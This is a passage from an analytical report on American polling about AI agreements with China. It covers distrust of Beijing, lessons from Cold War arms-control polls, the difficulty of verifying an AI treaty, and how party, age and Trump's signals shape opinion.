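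| 5 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Part of a package that 77% of Republicans supported | Never on its own |
| 6 | Channel for reporting AI incidents | Support for cooperation in general | Never |
| 7 | Sharing methods for testing advanced models | 53% against companies sharing AI research with Chinese companies | Never |
| 8 | Binding cap or halt on AI development in both countries | Mixed results on slowing down at home | Never |
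| 9 | Chip sales in exchange for safety commitments | 58% for banning all AI chip sales | Never |

A low rank can reflect either weak support or missing evidence. The incident channel ranks sixth only because no pollster has described it to respondents, and it would probably rank higher if one did. The weapons ban would rank first on survey quality alone, but it ranks third because the survey didn't ask respondents to imagine signing it with China.

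Support for the cap is the hardest to judge. In the 2024 poll that TIME reported, half of voters wanted the United States to stop any country from building powerful AI, and they would presumably like the goal of a cap. But they were endorsing restrictions that the United States would enforce on others from a position of strength, whereas a treaty with China would require American companies to stop as well. The split that Goddard reports in the Politico poll suggests how divisive that could be. A pollster could measure how much China's participation matters to voters by asking half of a sample about an American slowdown and the other half about one that China had to join under inspection.

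## Distrusting Beijing while wanting an agreement with it

If support for cooperation on AI is as high as NTI's poll found, at least half the public dislikes China but wants to work with it. During the Cold War, most Americans likewise supported nuclear talks with a Soviet government they did not trust. But they also wanted strict inspections, and no inspection system for AI exists yet.

### How many people hold both views

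In March 2026, 71% of Pew Research Center's respondents viewed China unfavorably. In September, 79% of NTI's said that working with China on catastrophic threats serves American security. Imagine 100 people who match both results. Of these, 71 dislike China and 21 don't favor cooperation. Even if all 21 also dislike China, another 50 people dislike China and favor cooperation anyway. As a formula:

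minimum overlap = % who dislike China + % who favor cooperation − 100

Those 50 people are about 70% of everyone who dislikes China.

The calculation assumes the two polls covered the same people at the same time. The registered voters NTI polled probably like China a little less than adults in general do, which would raise the minimum, but opinion may have improved between March and September, which would lower it. On Pew's September thermometer, 54% rated China coldly, which gives a minimum of 33%.

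The calculation also assumes that every answer reflects what the respondent thinks, and NTI's 79% may be too high because the question apparently mentioned dangers but no drawbacks. If support were 55% on a more balanced question, at least 26% of the public would hold both views. The minimum would reach zero only if support fell to 29%, and no published poll on AI cooperation seems to have found support that low.

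The true overlap is larger than the minimum unless everyone who opposes cooperation also dislikes China. American Compass's poll before the Beijing summit gives a rough idea of how much larger. In that poll, 55% of China hawks and 66% of all voters wanted an economic deal. Hawks made up 39% of the sample, so about 73% of the other voters must have wanted one, 18 points more than the hawks. The last column of the table assumes the same 18-point gap between people who dislike China and everyone else.

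| Support for cooperation | Minimum overlap | Minimum as a share of those who dislike China | Likely overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79% (NTI) | 50% | 70% | about 52% |
| 55% (hypothetical) | 26% | 37% | about 35% |
| 51% (Fox News, on coordinating with other countries) | 22% | 31% | about 33% |

The American Compass poll is also one of the few that directly measure the overlap. About 21% of the voters it surveyed were hawks who wanted a deal. But it covered economic cooperation, which people may judge differently from an AI agreement. Yu (余) breaks down NTI's results by party and age but not by opinion of China. NTI could provide this missing breakdown by publishing how the voters who see China as an adversary in AI answered its questions on cooperation.

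### Deals with a rival

Three things could explain why some people distrust Beijing and still want an agreement with it. They may want agreements with a rival because the agreements protect them, they may be answering an unfamiliar question casually, or pollsters' wording may have produced most of the support.

If people want agreements for their own protection, support should stay high even when China is very unpopular, and supporters should care more about danger than about friendship. A 2023 survey fits both predictions. *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports that 88% of 1,000 adults agreed that the United States should negotiate a nuclear arms control treaty with China. Earlier in 2023, Pew found that 83% of adults viewed China unfavorably, the highest share in its series. At least 71% of adults must have both disliked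 China and wanted treaty negotiations, or 86% of those who disliked China.

The supporters' most common reason was that fewer weapons would lower the risk of nuclear war. Only about a quarter thought arms control agreements should mainly serve to improve relations between the countries that sign them.

Polls on other subjects also find people who fear China but want agreements with it. *Top Takeaways on US-China Polling* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2025) reports a 20-point swing since 2023 toward making strategic trade agreements with China instead of simply "standing up" to it, yet 79% of voters were deeply concerned about China's growing dominance of supply chains. In National Security Action's *American Public Opinion on Trump's Approach to China* (2025), 70% of voters worried more about tensions escalating into direct conflict than about the United States not standing up to China strongly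 enough. National Security Action is an advocacy group, and this comparison suits its case against Trump's China policy. Still, fear of war is a plausible reason to want an agreement with a country one dislikes.

Climate change is a closer parallel because it is also a danger that neither country can remove alone. Asia Society's *Understanding American Voter Attitudes Toward U.S.-China Climate Cooperation*, from Joe Biden's presidency, found that nearly half of voters wanted the American and Chinese militaries to work together more on climate risks and disaster preparedness. Voters also backed a carbon border tax to pressure China, and an overwhelming majority thought China should become carbon neutral much sooner than 2060.

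Americans also supported both competition and agreement in the 1960s and 1970s, when Washington was deciding whether to build a system to shoot down Soviet missiles. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989) reviewed more than 500 surveys taken between 1938 and 1988. At least a plurality supported building the system, and at least 60% supported an agreement with Moscow to limit such systems. Some people may have seen the weapons as insurance in case the talks failed. Americans who want both to outpace China in AI and to work with it may think the same way.

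But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the 18-point gap in the American Compass poll suggests that hostility to China reduces support for deals with it, even beneficial ones.

### Casual answers

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on policy questions and answer pollsters almost at random. John Zaller made a milder argument in 1992, that most people have a mixture of ideas about an issue and answer according to whichever come to mind first. If either is right about AI agreements, many people should say "not sure" when a poll allows it, and new information should easily change their answers.

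Only 15% of Smetana and colleagues' respondents knew what New START did, and about half had never heard of it, although it was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. After a short description, 94% called it important for American security, so at least 79% called it important despite not knowing what it did a few minutes earlier. AI agreements are even less familiar, and in the America's New Majority Project poll, raising the prospect of a Chinese lead cut support for limits on AI by 16 points.

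In the CBS News poll of September 2026, most adults said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but people also tended to want AI development to slow down. Doing both would be hard, but it could happen if China slowed down too or if the United States had a large enough lead. Some respondents had probably thought of that, while others may have agreed with two ideas because each sounded attractive.

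Random guessing can't explain a result as lopsided as NTI's, though. At most 15% of voters picked advancing AI as fast as possible in NTI's forced choice. If voters without an opinion split evenly, they made up at most 30% of the total, and that many only if everyone else chose cooperation. If more than 30% had no opinion, they must have leaned toward cooperation, either because they liked the idea or because the question made it sound good.

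People can also have firm views about a danger and only vague ones about treaties. Graham found that detailed knowledge of nuclear issues was extremely low, and that the public knew roughly twice as much about the weapons as about the negotiations. Even so, opinion on arms control was fairly stable over four decades. This stability is evidence that people weren't answering at random, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because individuals can change their minds in opposite directions while the totals hardly move. Pew found this when it asked the same people about China in 2020 and 2022.

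The Program for Public Consultation provides stronger evidence. Its respondents heard the case against a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and 74% then supported the treaty. If most support had been casual, the opposing arguments should have reduced it more. Researchers could test this better by asking the same people about an AI agreement twice, several months apart, and counting how many gave the same answer.

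### The effect of wording

Support was much lower when Fox News offered respondents an attractive alternative, as would be expected if wording produced most of it. In that poll, 51% favored coordinating with other countries over acting independently. Even at that level of support, at least 22% of the public must both dislike China and favor coordination, so wording can reduce the overlap but not eliminate it.

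The gap between support for a general idea and support for a specific agreement may matter more. In the 1970s, about 70% of Americans supported negotiating with Moscow on nuclear weapons, according to Graham. Several leading pollsters, including President Jimmy Carter's own, Pat Caddell, concluded that the public would strongly support SALT II, the treaty Carter's government was negotiating to limit long-range missiles and bombers. Other experts, including Bud Roper of the Roper Organization, pointed to polls in which only a plurality favored the treaty.

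Roper's side was right. Five NBC News and Associated Press polls in 1979 each asked about both arms control in general and SALT II, and Graham considers them conclusive evidence that the public distinguished between the two. Neither kind of question was misleading, because someone can sincerely want talks and still dislike the resulting treaty.

NTI's questions resemble the ones about negotiating in general. If only 45% of the public supported an actual AI treaty, at least 16% would both dislike China and support the treaty, compared with at least 50% who both dislike China and favor cooperation in general. Self-interest seems to be the best explanation for why people hold both attitudes, but the overlap is probably much larger because the questions include so little detail about the terms of an agreement.

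### Distrust of Chinese compliance

The hardest objection to an AI agreement is that China might sign it and then cheat. In 2024, America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. Most Democrats (66%) shared this distrust.

No pollster seems to have repeated the question since. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in Xi fell from 79% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. If distrust of Chinese compliance fell by the same 8 points, it would now be about 66%, still a large majority. The project's wording may also have raised the original figure, because "Chinese Communist Party" probably sounds more threatening than "China" to many Americans.

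Some voters who distrust Beijing still want limits on AI. In the same survey, 50% of voters preferred limits on American AI development even after considering that China might take the lead. At least 24% (50 + 74 − 100) must have wanted those limits while distrusting Beijing. These voters would accept restrictions on American companies without any promise from China, so the risk that China might break a promise would not be a strong reason for them to reject an agreement.

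Cheating matters more to opponents of agreements. Smetana and colleagues asked people who rejected nuclear arms control talks with China for their reasons. By far the most common answer, at 39%, was that China would cheat. Another 22% objected to China's behavior toward Taiwan and the United States, 13% doubted that the American government could negotiate good terms, and about 10% wanted no limits on the American arsenal. Opponents made up only about 12% of the sample, or some 120 people, so the 39% could be off by about 9 points.

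### Why distrust can increase demand for inspection

The America's New Majority Project question did not mention inspections. A person could doubt that China would keep a promise and still support an agreement if inspectors would catch any cheating.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 point to the United States if China complies and costs it 2 points if China cheats without getting caught. Let p be the probability that China complies. The agreement is then worthwhile if

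p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2

which requires p to be above 67%. Someone who thinks China is 40% likely to comply should reject it.

If inspectors catch 80% of cheating early enough to prevent the damage, the expected loss from cheating falls from 2 points to 0.4. The agreement is then worthwhile if China's chance of complying is above 29%, so the person who put that chance at 40% should now accept it.

Inspections also matter more to people who trust China less. By the same numbers, they add 0.96 points for someone who thinks China is 40% likely to comply, 0.16 points for someone who thinks it is 90% likely, and nothing for someone who is certain it will.

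The calculation leaves out two factors that could matter a great deal. Fear of getting caught might make China more likely to comply, which would strengthen the case for an agreement. But inspectors would presumably visit American sites too, and some people would object to that. Someone who thinks China is almost certain to cheat, or could easily fool inspectors, should reject the agreement either way.

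### Agreements with Moscow

Americans faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, and polls from April 1954 show how much their answers depended on whether the question mentioned inspections. According to Graham's collection of polls, 60% thought the United States should agree not to use atomic weapons. When Gallup asked that month about plans to outlaw atomic and hydrogen bombs, 69% wanted to keep trying for an agreement but accept no plan without strict inspection, and 13% wanted to give up trying. If both polls represented the public well, at least 29% of Americans supported a promise not to use atomic weapons when inspections weren't mentioned, but would have insisted on inspections when they were.

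In June 1955, NORC found that 40% of Americans wanted to sign a pledge not to use atomic bombs but did not think Russia would live up to its agreements. Another 54% opposed signing, so at most 6% could have both supported the pledge and trusted Moscow. When interviewers asked the 40% why they would sign anyway, some said it was worth trying or would show America's desire for peace. Others said that if the Russians broke the agreement, the United States could too.

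The table compares support for later agreements with distrust of the other side. The last column contains several measures, so its figures are not directly comparable.

| Agreement | Support | Distrust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 63% of those who had heard of it | 60% of opponents did not trust the Russians |
| SALT II, 1978–79 | About 70% for negotiating, less than half for the treaty | 64–71% said the Russians could not be trusted to keep agreements |
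| Nuclear treaty with China, 2023 | 88% for negotiating | 39% of opponents expected China to cheat |
| Replacement for New START, 2026 | 91% for negotiating | Not asked |

The test ban shows that a treaty can be popular without much trust. It prohibited nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could usually detect them from a distance. Only 17% of people who had heard of the treaty wanted the Senate to reject it, and most of those opponents gave distrust as their reason. Some supporters also told Gallup that they did not trust the Russians.

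Distrust was also common shortly before Washington and Moscow signed the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. In four Los Angeles Times polls between 1982 and 1985, 66% to 68% of Americans said the Soviet Union could not be trusted to keep its part of a nuclear agreement. The treaty let each side inspect the other's missile sites, which may have reassured skeptics, but Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms could have done so too.

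Polls on New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, show that Americans sometimes accept a promise from a country they distrust. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and later offered to keep to the treaty's limits voluntarily for a year after it expired in February 2026. In NTI's January poll, 87% of voters wanted to accept the offer, and 72% thought that removing all limits would make the United States less secure. An earlier survey by the University of Maryland's security studies center, CISSM, found that eight in ten Americans supported extending the treaty.

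A one-year promise not to build up is easier to accept than a new limit, because the United States would give up little and could respond if Russia cheated. NTI's summary of the question also doesn't mention inspections. Some of the 87% might have hesitated if they had been told that inspection rights would expire with the treaty.

Inspections do not guarantee public support either. International inspectors monitored Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the deal still became a partisan issue. Smetana and colleagues treat this as a warning and advise supporters of arms control to explain how agreements between countries that distrust each other rely on verification.

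### Experiments on treaty terms

Polls on real treaties can't isolate the effect of inspections, because each treaty also differs in its cost, its partners and the politics of its time. Researchers can isolate it with conjoint experiments, which they have run mostly on climate agreements. Bechtel and Scheve ran a large survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Germany for *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013).

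Some of the terms they studied would matter for AI. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, which applies the same approach to pandemic agreements, cites their work as evidence that costs at home, enforcement and the participation of other countries can strongly affect support. The polls on AI cooperation with China mostly leave out all three or mention them only in passing.

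Another experiment tested whether public support for the Paris climate agreement falls when other countries break their promises. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed 3,007 people in the United States and 3,000 in China and gave them randomly chosen information about other countries' behavior. People in both countries cared a lot about how much other countries contributed, but the researchers concluded that other countries' failures were unlikely to undermine support for the agreement.

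This suggests that cheating by China would not automatically turn Americans against an agreement. But they would probably tolerate less cheating on an AI agreement than on a climate one. American emission cuts still do some good if China breaks a climate promise, whereas China could gain a military or commercial advantage from American restraint if it secretly broke a limit on AI development. Repeating the experiment with an AI agreement would show how much that difference matters.

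### Where AI differs

Verifying an AI agreement could be harder than verifying a nuclear one. In the early 1970s, Washington and Moscow checked each other's compliance with satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies, according to the paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Satellites can find both missile silos and large data centers, but they can't show whether the computers inside a data center are training a forbidden model or running an online shop.

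Inspectors would therefore probably need access to the buildings or to records of how companies use their chips. The paper proposes an international AI agency that could eventually conduct inspections, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear power plants. However, it says an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could not inspect Chinese data centers, so it would do little to reassure the 74% who expect China to break its word.

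Companies may resist inspections too. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a plan to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies could make the same argument about their models' code and data. Many voters might agree, since 53% of YouGov's respondents opposed sharing AI research with Chinese companies.

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI inspections, but not about inspections in China. In February 2024, 77% of registered voters supported an international agency that would set standards for large AI projects and have the authority to monitor and inspect them, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The survey also presented arguments against its proposals, including a warning that international agencies may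 abuse their power, and majorities found many of these arguments convincing.

In the same year, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. If the two polls represent the same public, at least 51% of Americans (77 + 74 − 100) both distrusted Beijing and wanted an agency with inspection powers. This is consistent with distrust increasing demand for inspections, but doesn't prove it. The agency would set standards for large AI projects in general, and many respondents may have wanted it to watch American companies, not Chinese ones.

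Pollsters could adapt questions from the Cold War to AI. In 1955, NORC asked whether the United States should let international inspectors visit its military bases if Russia and other countries did the same. An AI version would ask about American and Chinese data centers. In 1982, CBS News and The New York Times asked supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons whether they would still want one if either side could cheat undetected, and asked opponents whether they would change their minds if each side could catch the other cheating. Asking both groups the same questions about an AI agreement would show how much support depends on verification.

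Some people might reject inspectors because they dislike international bodies, whatever they think of China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experimental survey on AI regulation, includes a question on whether respondents' country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its national sovereignty. The answers could help to distinguish these people from those who reject inspectors because of their views on China.

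Even with good inspections, voters might not be able to judge whether the terms were strict enough, and members of Congress have a similar problem. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue in *Ratification Premium* that leaders seen as soft on defense can win over well-informed legislators with concessions on other matters. Those legislators can then signal to their colleagues that an arms control deal is safe. Few people are yet trusted to judge AI agreements in this way, because no government has ever had to verify one.

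Some AI agreements would not need inspections, though. If China failed to report an accident through the incident channel, the United States would know about as much as it did before the channel existed. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is hard to verify, but Beijing has its own reasons not to let a machine decide whether to use them. A limit on developing more powerful AI depends most on verification, because secret cheating could be profitable and dangerous.

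## Differences by party and age, and the effect of political leaders

Republicans dislike China more than Democrats do, and older Americans dislike it more than younger ones. Even so, about three-quarters of Republicans back working with China on AI risk, at least when the question mentions no drawbacks. President Trump has been friendlier toward Xi since late 2025, but few Republicans seem to have changed their minds because of it.

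### Party differences

All of the figures below are from 2026. The thermometer rows show average ratings from 0 to 100, and the other rows show percentages.

| Measure | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favorable opinion of China, February | 18% | 38% | 42% | Gallup |
| Favorable opinion of China, March | 18% | – | 34% | Silver and Clancy |
| China is an enemy, January | 44% | – | 14% | Silver and Clancy |
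| Thermometer rating of China, July | 31 | 42 | 45 | Kafura |
| Thermometer rating of China, September | 29 | – | 43 | Pew Research Center |
| Ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China, March | 87% | 65% | 61% | Chicago Council on Global Affairs |
| US leadership in AI extremely or very important, June | 54% | – | 34% | Pew Research Center |
| Work with China on AI and other shared dangers, September | about 75% | – | higher | Yu (余) |

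Pew, whose data Silver and Clancy report, counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party. Gallup and the Chicago Council list independents separately. This difference probably explains why Gallup and Pew both found that 18% of Republicans viewed China favorably, although Gallup's figure for all adults was 7 points higher than Pew's. Independents who lean Republican are likely to view China more favorably than committed Republicans do, so including them would raise Pew's figure for Republicans.

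Pew's March survey covered 3,507 adults, so each party group probably had about 1,600 people and a margin of error of 2 or 3 points. In the smaller polls by Gallup and NTI, the margin for Republicans was probably 5 or 6 points, so the true share behind NTI's "about three-quarters" could easily be 70% or 80%.

The party gap in favorability is fairly new. In 2006, 54% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats viewed China favorably, and in 2018 the shares were still close, at 37% and 40%. By March 2026 Democrats were 16 points more favorable. Pew's move from telephone to online interviews doesn't explain the change, because when Pew used both methods in the spring of 2020, both showed a 7-point gap.

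The parties disagree most about policies that restrict ordinary trade and student exchange. The Chicago Council found that 74% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would raise tariffs on Chinese goods, and that 69% of Republicans would limit the number of Chinese students, while 74% of Democrats opposed this. But majorities of both parties would ban high-tech sales to China.

AI divides the parties less than tariffs do. In the Politico poll that Goddard describes, Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the U.S. lead in AI over other countries. Swartz reports that Republicans in the Change Research survey were more likely than other voters to oppose AI regulation, but more of them favored it than opposed it, even if China might take the lead.

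If about 80% of Republicans view China unfavorably and 75% back cooperation on shared dangers, at least 55% must hold both attitudes, even though they seem to conflict. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the one for the whole public.

### The split among Republicans

In July 2026, 61% of Republicans told the Chicago Council that they supported Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. Of these, 63% wanted to limit the growth of China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred friendly cooperation and engagement. The two groups also differed on more specific policies in the Council's spring survey.

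| Policy | MAGA Republicans | Other Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the growth of China's power (July 2025) | 69% | 51% |
| Limit the growth of China's power (July 2026) | 63% | at most 43% |
| Raise tariffs on Chinese goods (2026) | 82% | 52% |
| Cut trade significantly, even at a cost to consumers (2026) | 66% | 47% |
| Limit the number of Chinese students (2026) | 77% | 47% |

The July figures, weighted by the size of the two groups, imply that at most 45% of all Republicans favor cooperation. The majority in favor among Republicans outside the movement could be due to sampling error. If the 2026 survey was as large as the previous year's and 30% of respondents were Republicans, it included only about 250 Republicans outside the movement, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points. The 20-point difference between the two groups is much too large to be sampling error.

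Trump's approach to Xi is closer to that of Republicans outside his movement. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, he declined to raise China's support for Iran and Russia or alleged espionage involving the chip company Nvidia, and argued that the United States spies too, according to Newsweek's *Poll of the day* (2026).

The Americans who most favor engagement with China are mostly people who dislike the president. In the July survey, 72% of liberal Democrats wanted cooperation, but in March only 11% of Democrats were confident that Trump could make good decisions about China, compared with 71% of Republicans. In a survey on 9–15 November, 67% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats had a favorable view of him, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Trump, Key Administration Officials and Democratic Congressional Leaders* (2026).

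If Trump signed an AI agreement with Beijing, many of his supporters would have to trust his judgment over their own preference for limiting China. They might do so readily if the deal seemed to benefit the United States, since both MAGA and other Republicans support lowering tariffs in exchange for farm sales.

### Age differences

On many questions about China, the oldest and youngest Americans are further apart than the two parties. The youngest and oldest groups differ by about 30 points on each question in this table. Two of the questions come from Jin and Kafura's comparison of generations, in which Gen Z means people born from 1997 on and Boomers means those born between 1946 and 1964. The Taiwan question comes from YouGov's *How Americans view US-China relations*.

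| Question | Youngest group | Oldest group | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China is an adversary in AI development | 15% (18–29) | 46% (65 and over) | Yu (余) |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 26% (18–29) | 56% (65 and over) | Pew Research Center |
| Take a strong stand to protect Taiwan | 21% (under 30) | 51% (65 and over) | YouGov |
| China's rise is a critical threat | 34% (Gen Z) | 62% (Boomers) | Jin and Kafura |
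| Ban sensitive high-tech sales to China | 49% (Gen Z) | 80% (Boomers) | Jin and Kafura |

Younger Americans are more often Democrats, but views of China differ by both party and age. In Pew's January survey, 55% of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32% of younger Republicans, 18% of older Democrats and 10% of younger Democrats. On this question, younger Republicans were closer to older Democrats than to older Republicans.

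Young Americans' more positive views of China sometimes reflect uncertainty. When asked to choose a label for the U.S.-China relationship, 27% of Gen Z and 28% of Millennials (born 1981–1996) said they did not know. Adults under 50 are still about twice as likely to rate China coldly as warmly on Pew's thermometer (47% to 24%).

Younger people are not always more supportive of deals. Among Boomers, 80% supported the exchange of lower tariffs for farm purchases, compared with 64% of Gen Z. Young adults seem more positive about the overall economic relationship with China. In the American Compass (2026) survey, 82% of Gen Z voters said the relationship had been mostly good for the United States, compared with 59% of all voters.

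### Generation or stage of life

Young Americans may keep their friendlier views of China as they age, which would gradually change public opinion. Researchers call this a generational effect. Alternatively, young Americans may become more hostile as they grow older, and the next generation of young people would replace them as the friendlier group. This is called an age effect. A period effect is a change caused by events that affect everyone at the time, such as a pandemic or a trade war.

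Separating these is difficult because of a simple identity:

age = year of the survey − year of birth

A single survey can't separate the effects of age and generation, because people of the same age were all born in about the same year. Repeated surveys help, but any two of age, birth year and survey year determine the third, so researchers always have to assume something about one effect to estimate the others.

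On Pew's thermometer, the gap between adults under 50 and older adults has stayed at around 10 points for a decade, even though millions of people turned 50 in that time. This could be because people's views of China change as they age, but lasting differences between generations could produce the same pattern. Suppose that nobody's views change with age and that people born ten years later are always 4 points warmer toward China. Over a decade, both groups would become 4 points warmer as new people joined them, and the gap between them would stay the same.

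Jin and Kafura's data are more useful because they follow the same generations from one survey to the next. In 2024 the generations barely differed on whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China, but a year later there was a clear gap.

| Generation | For cooperation, 2024 | For cooperation, 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Z | 38% | 59% | +21 |
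| Millennials | 42% | 58% | +16 |
| Gen X (born 1965–1980) | 40% | 48% | +8 |
| Boomers | 38% | 48% | +10 |

Neither aging nor generational replacement can explain a 21-point shift between annual surveys, because people age only a year in that time and few new adults join the population. Something in that year must have affected younger people more, perhaps the tariffs or Trump's return to office. Opinion that changed so quickly could also change back.

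Views of China as a threat are better evidence of a lasting difference between generations. The share of Boomers who saw China's rise as a critical threat rose from 42% in January 2020 to 70% in 2023, and it was still 62% in 2025. Gen X followed a similar path. Among Gen Z the share fell from 50% in 2020 to 34% in 2025, although it should have risen as they grew older if the difference were due to age.

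However, only the oldest members of Gen Z, aged 18 to 23, were adults in 2020, so few of them can have been in that year's sample. By 2025 the group also included people who had been too young to take part five years earlier. Some of the fall may come from these new adults rather than from people changing their minds.

Even a real generational effect would change national opinion slowly. If 5% of the adult population turned over between 2023 and 2026, and the new adults were 30 points more favorable to China than those who died, the national figure would rise by 1.5 points. Pew recorded a 13-point rise, so most of it must have come from people changing their minds.

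Pew could test the generational explanation with its records, which go back to 2005. People who were 18 to 29 in 2006 are now about 38 to 49. If they were friendlier to China than the average adult in 2006 and still are by a similar margin, that would suggest a generational effect. If they have moved toward the average, aging is the likelier explanation. A panel that questioned the same people for 20 years would provide stronger evidence.

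### How leaders' signals work

An elite cue works when a leader takes a position and supporters hear about it and adopt it because they trust the leader and have no firm opinion of their own. It can fail if supporters miss the news, hear the leader contradict himself, or already hold a view they are unwilling to give up. Opponents may respond to the same cue by moving in the opposite direction.

In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017), Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders argue that the effect of leaders' and experts' cues on public opinion depends on how far the public has already divided along party lines. On a divided issue, people pay attention to which party a message comes from. When the parties' voters mostly agree, information from experts or other leaders can move opinion regardless of party.

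Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff are more skeptical that leaders control opinion. In *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, they argue that people may know little about foreign affairs but still judge what leaders say by general principles, such as a preference for force or for compromise. In five survey experiments, they found that the opinions of ordinary people like the respondent had at least as much influence as those of political leaders.

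Both studies suggest that Trump's friendliness toward Xi might have a limited effect on public opinion of China. A MAGA voter who believes in confronting rivals, and whose friends do too, has two reasons to stay hostile to China even if Trump changes his tone.

### Whether Republicans followed Trump

Trump has sought warmer relations with Xi since the United States and China agreed to a trade truce in November 2025, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). If Republicans follow his lead, their opinion of China should have improved more than other Americans' since then.

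| Republicans' views | Before the truce | After the truce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favorable opinion of China (Gallup) | 23% (February 2025) | 18% (February 2026) |
| Favorable opinion of China (Silver and Clancy) | 16% (March 2025) | 18% (March 2026) |
| China is an enemy (Silver and Clancy) | 45% (March 2025) | 44% (January 2026) |
| Raise tariffs on Chinese goods (Chicago Council on Global Affairs) | 67% (August 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |

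None of these results shows clear warming. Gallup's 5-point drop could be chance, since the margin of error for a change between two samples of 300 Republicans is about 6 points at this level of support. Together with Pew's figures, it suggests that Republican opinion hardly moved. Over the same period, the share of Democrats who viewed China favorably rose from 26% to 34% in Pew's surveys.

Republicans' hostility toward China had dropped before Trump made his truce with Xi. The share of Republicans who called China an enemy fell from 59% in the spring of 2024 to 45% in March 2025, a larger fall than among Democrats. Trump had just returned to office, and Republicans may have felt safer with their own party in the White House, which is a different effect from following a president's position on China.

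Hostile signals from leaders seem to have had more effect. Between 2018 and 2019, as Trump's first trade war began, China's favorability fell by 17 points among Republicans and by 10 among Democrats. Republican opinion shifted more during Trump's disputes with allies. In the year to February 2026, as he argued with Canada about tariffs and called for it to become the 51st state, Canada's favorable rating fell from 85% to 62% among Republicans but rose from 92% to 95% among Democrats. Britain's rating among Republicans fell by 20 points.

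Gallup suggests that Republicans tend to back the United States when a Republican is president, and notes that left-of-center parties govern Canada and Britain. Whatever the cause, Republican opinion of a foreign country can change a great deal in a year.

Trump's message on China was less consistent. When Gallup conducted its interviews in February, the truce was only about three months old, and he still promoted tariffs as a success. MAGA Republicans largely agreed, so some of them may have been following his older message. Republicans had also been hostile toward China for much longer than toward Canada, and more of them may have held firm opinions about China.

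### After the Beijing summit

Later polls allow only a rough test of whether the May summit changed Republican opinion. Republicans' average rating of China on the Chicago Council's thermometer rose from 20 in August 2024 to 31 in July 2026, but the average rose more among independents (15 points) and Democrats (16 points). In September, Pew found that 10% of Republicans felt warm toward China, up from 5% in 2021, and that the share rating it zero had fallen from 37% to 19%. As with the national averages, much of the change could have come before the summit.

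Napolitan News Service's *Just Half Now Call China an Enemy of Democracy* (2026) reports a survey from the week after the summit in which 62% of Republican voters called China an enemy of democracy, down 12 percentage points from 2022. The share among Democrats fell by 22 points. Republicans moved in Trump's direction, but less than Democrats did.

The Council's question about limiting China's power is the most useful, because its two readings are only a year apart and the second came after the summit. MAGA Republicans, who should respond most strongly to Trump's signals, don't seem to have moved more than other Republicans. Support for limiting China's power fell by 6 points among MAGA Republicans and by at least 8 among other Republicans.

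However, a change in who identifies with MAGA could hide some of its effect. In the Council's spring surveys, 70% of Republicans said they supported the movement, compared with 61% in July. If the people who left were friendlier to China than those who stayed, the group would look more hostile even if nobody had changed their mind.

The newest figures also show little sign of warming. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) found that 60% of Americans called China unfriendly or an enemy on 20–23 November, just after Trump met Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin, up from 54% in May. The 6-point rise is only slightly larger than normal sampling error, and Putin's presence may have made China look worse. These figures cover the whole public, but if Republicans had warmed to China, other Americans must have cooled toward it enough to outweigh them.

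### Leaders and AI cooperation

Trump has also sent mixed signals on AI. He has said the United States must have the world's most powerful systems, but has also called for some safeguards and agreed to a dialogue with Beijing. A Republican who wanted to follow him could favor either faster development or more caution.

The May poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation named Trump in three of its ten questions. Besides the 77% support for testing AI systems and for negotiating with China, 89% of Republicans agreed with his call for safeguards against uncontrolled AI agents. Proposals that didn't name him had about as much support, with 85% in favor of independent audits of AI companies and 81% in favor of letting the government delay the release of a dangerous system. The proposals differ, so naming Trump may still have had an effect, but most Republicans evidently supported oversight even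 when he wasn't mentioned.

The same poll presented quotations from two members of Trump's circle. Among Republicans, 71% sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who promised to "make sure that things stay safe", and 12% with David Sacks, who wanted to "let the private sector cook". The result probably reflects the wording of the quotations more than opinions of the two men, since safety is an easier idea to support than an unexplained slogan.

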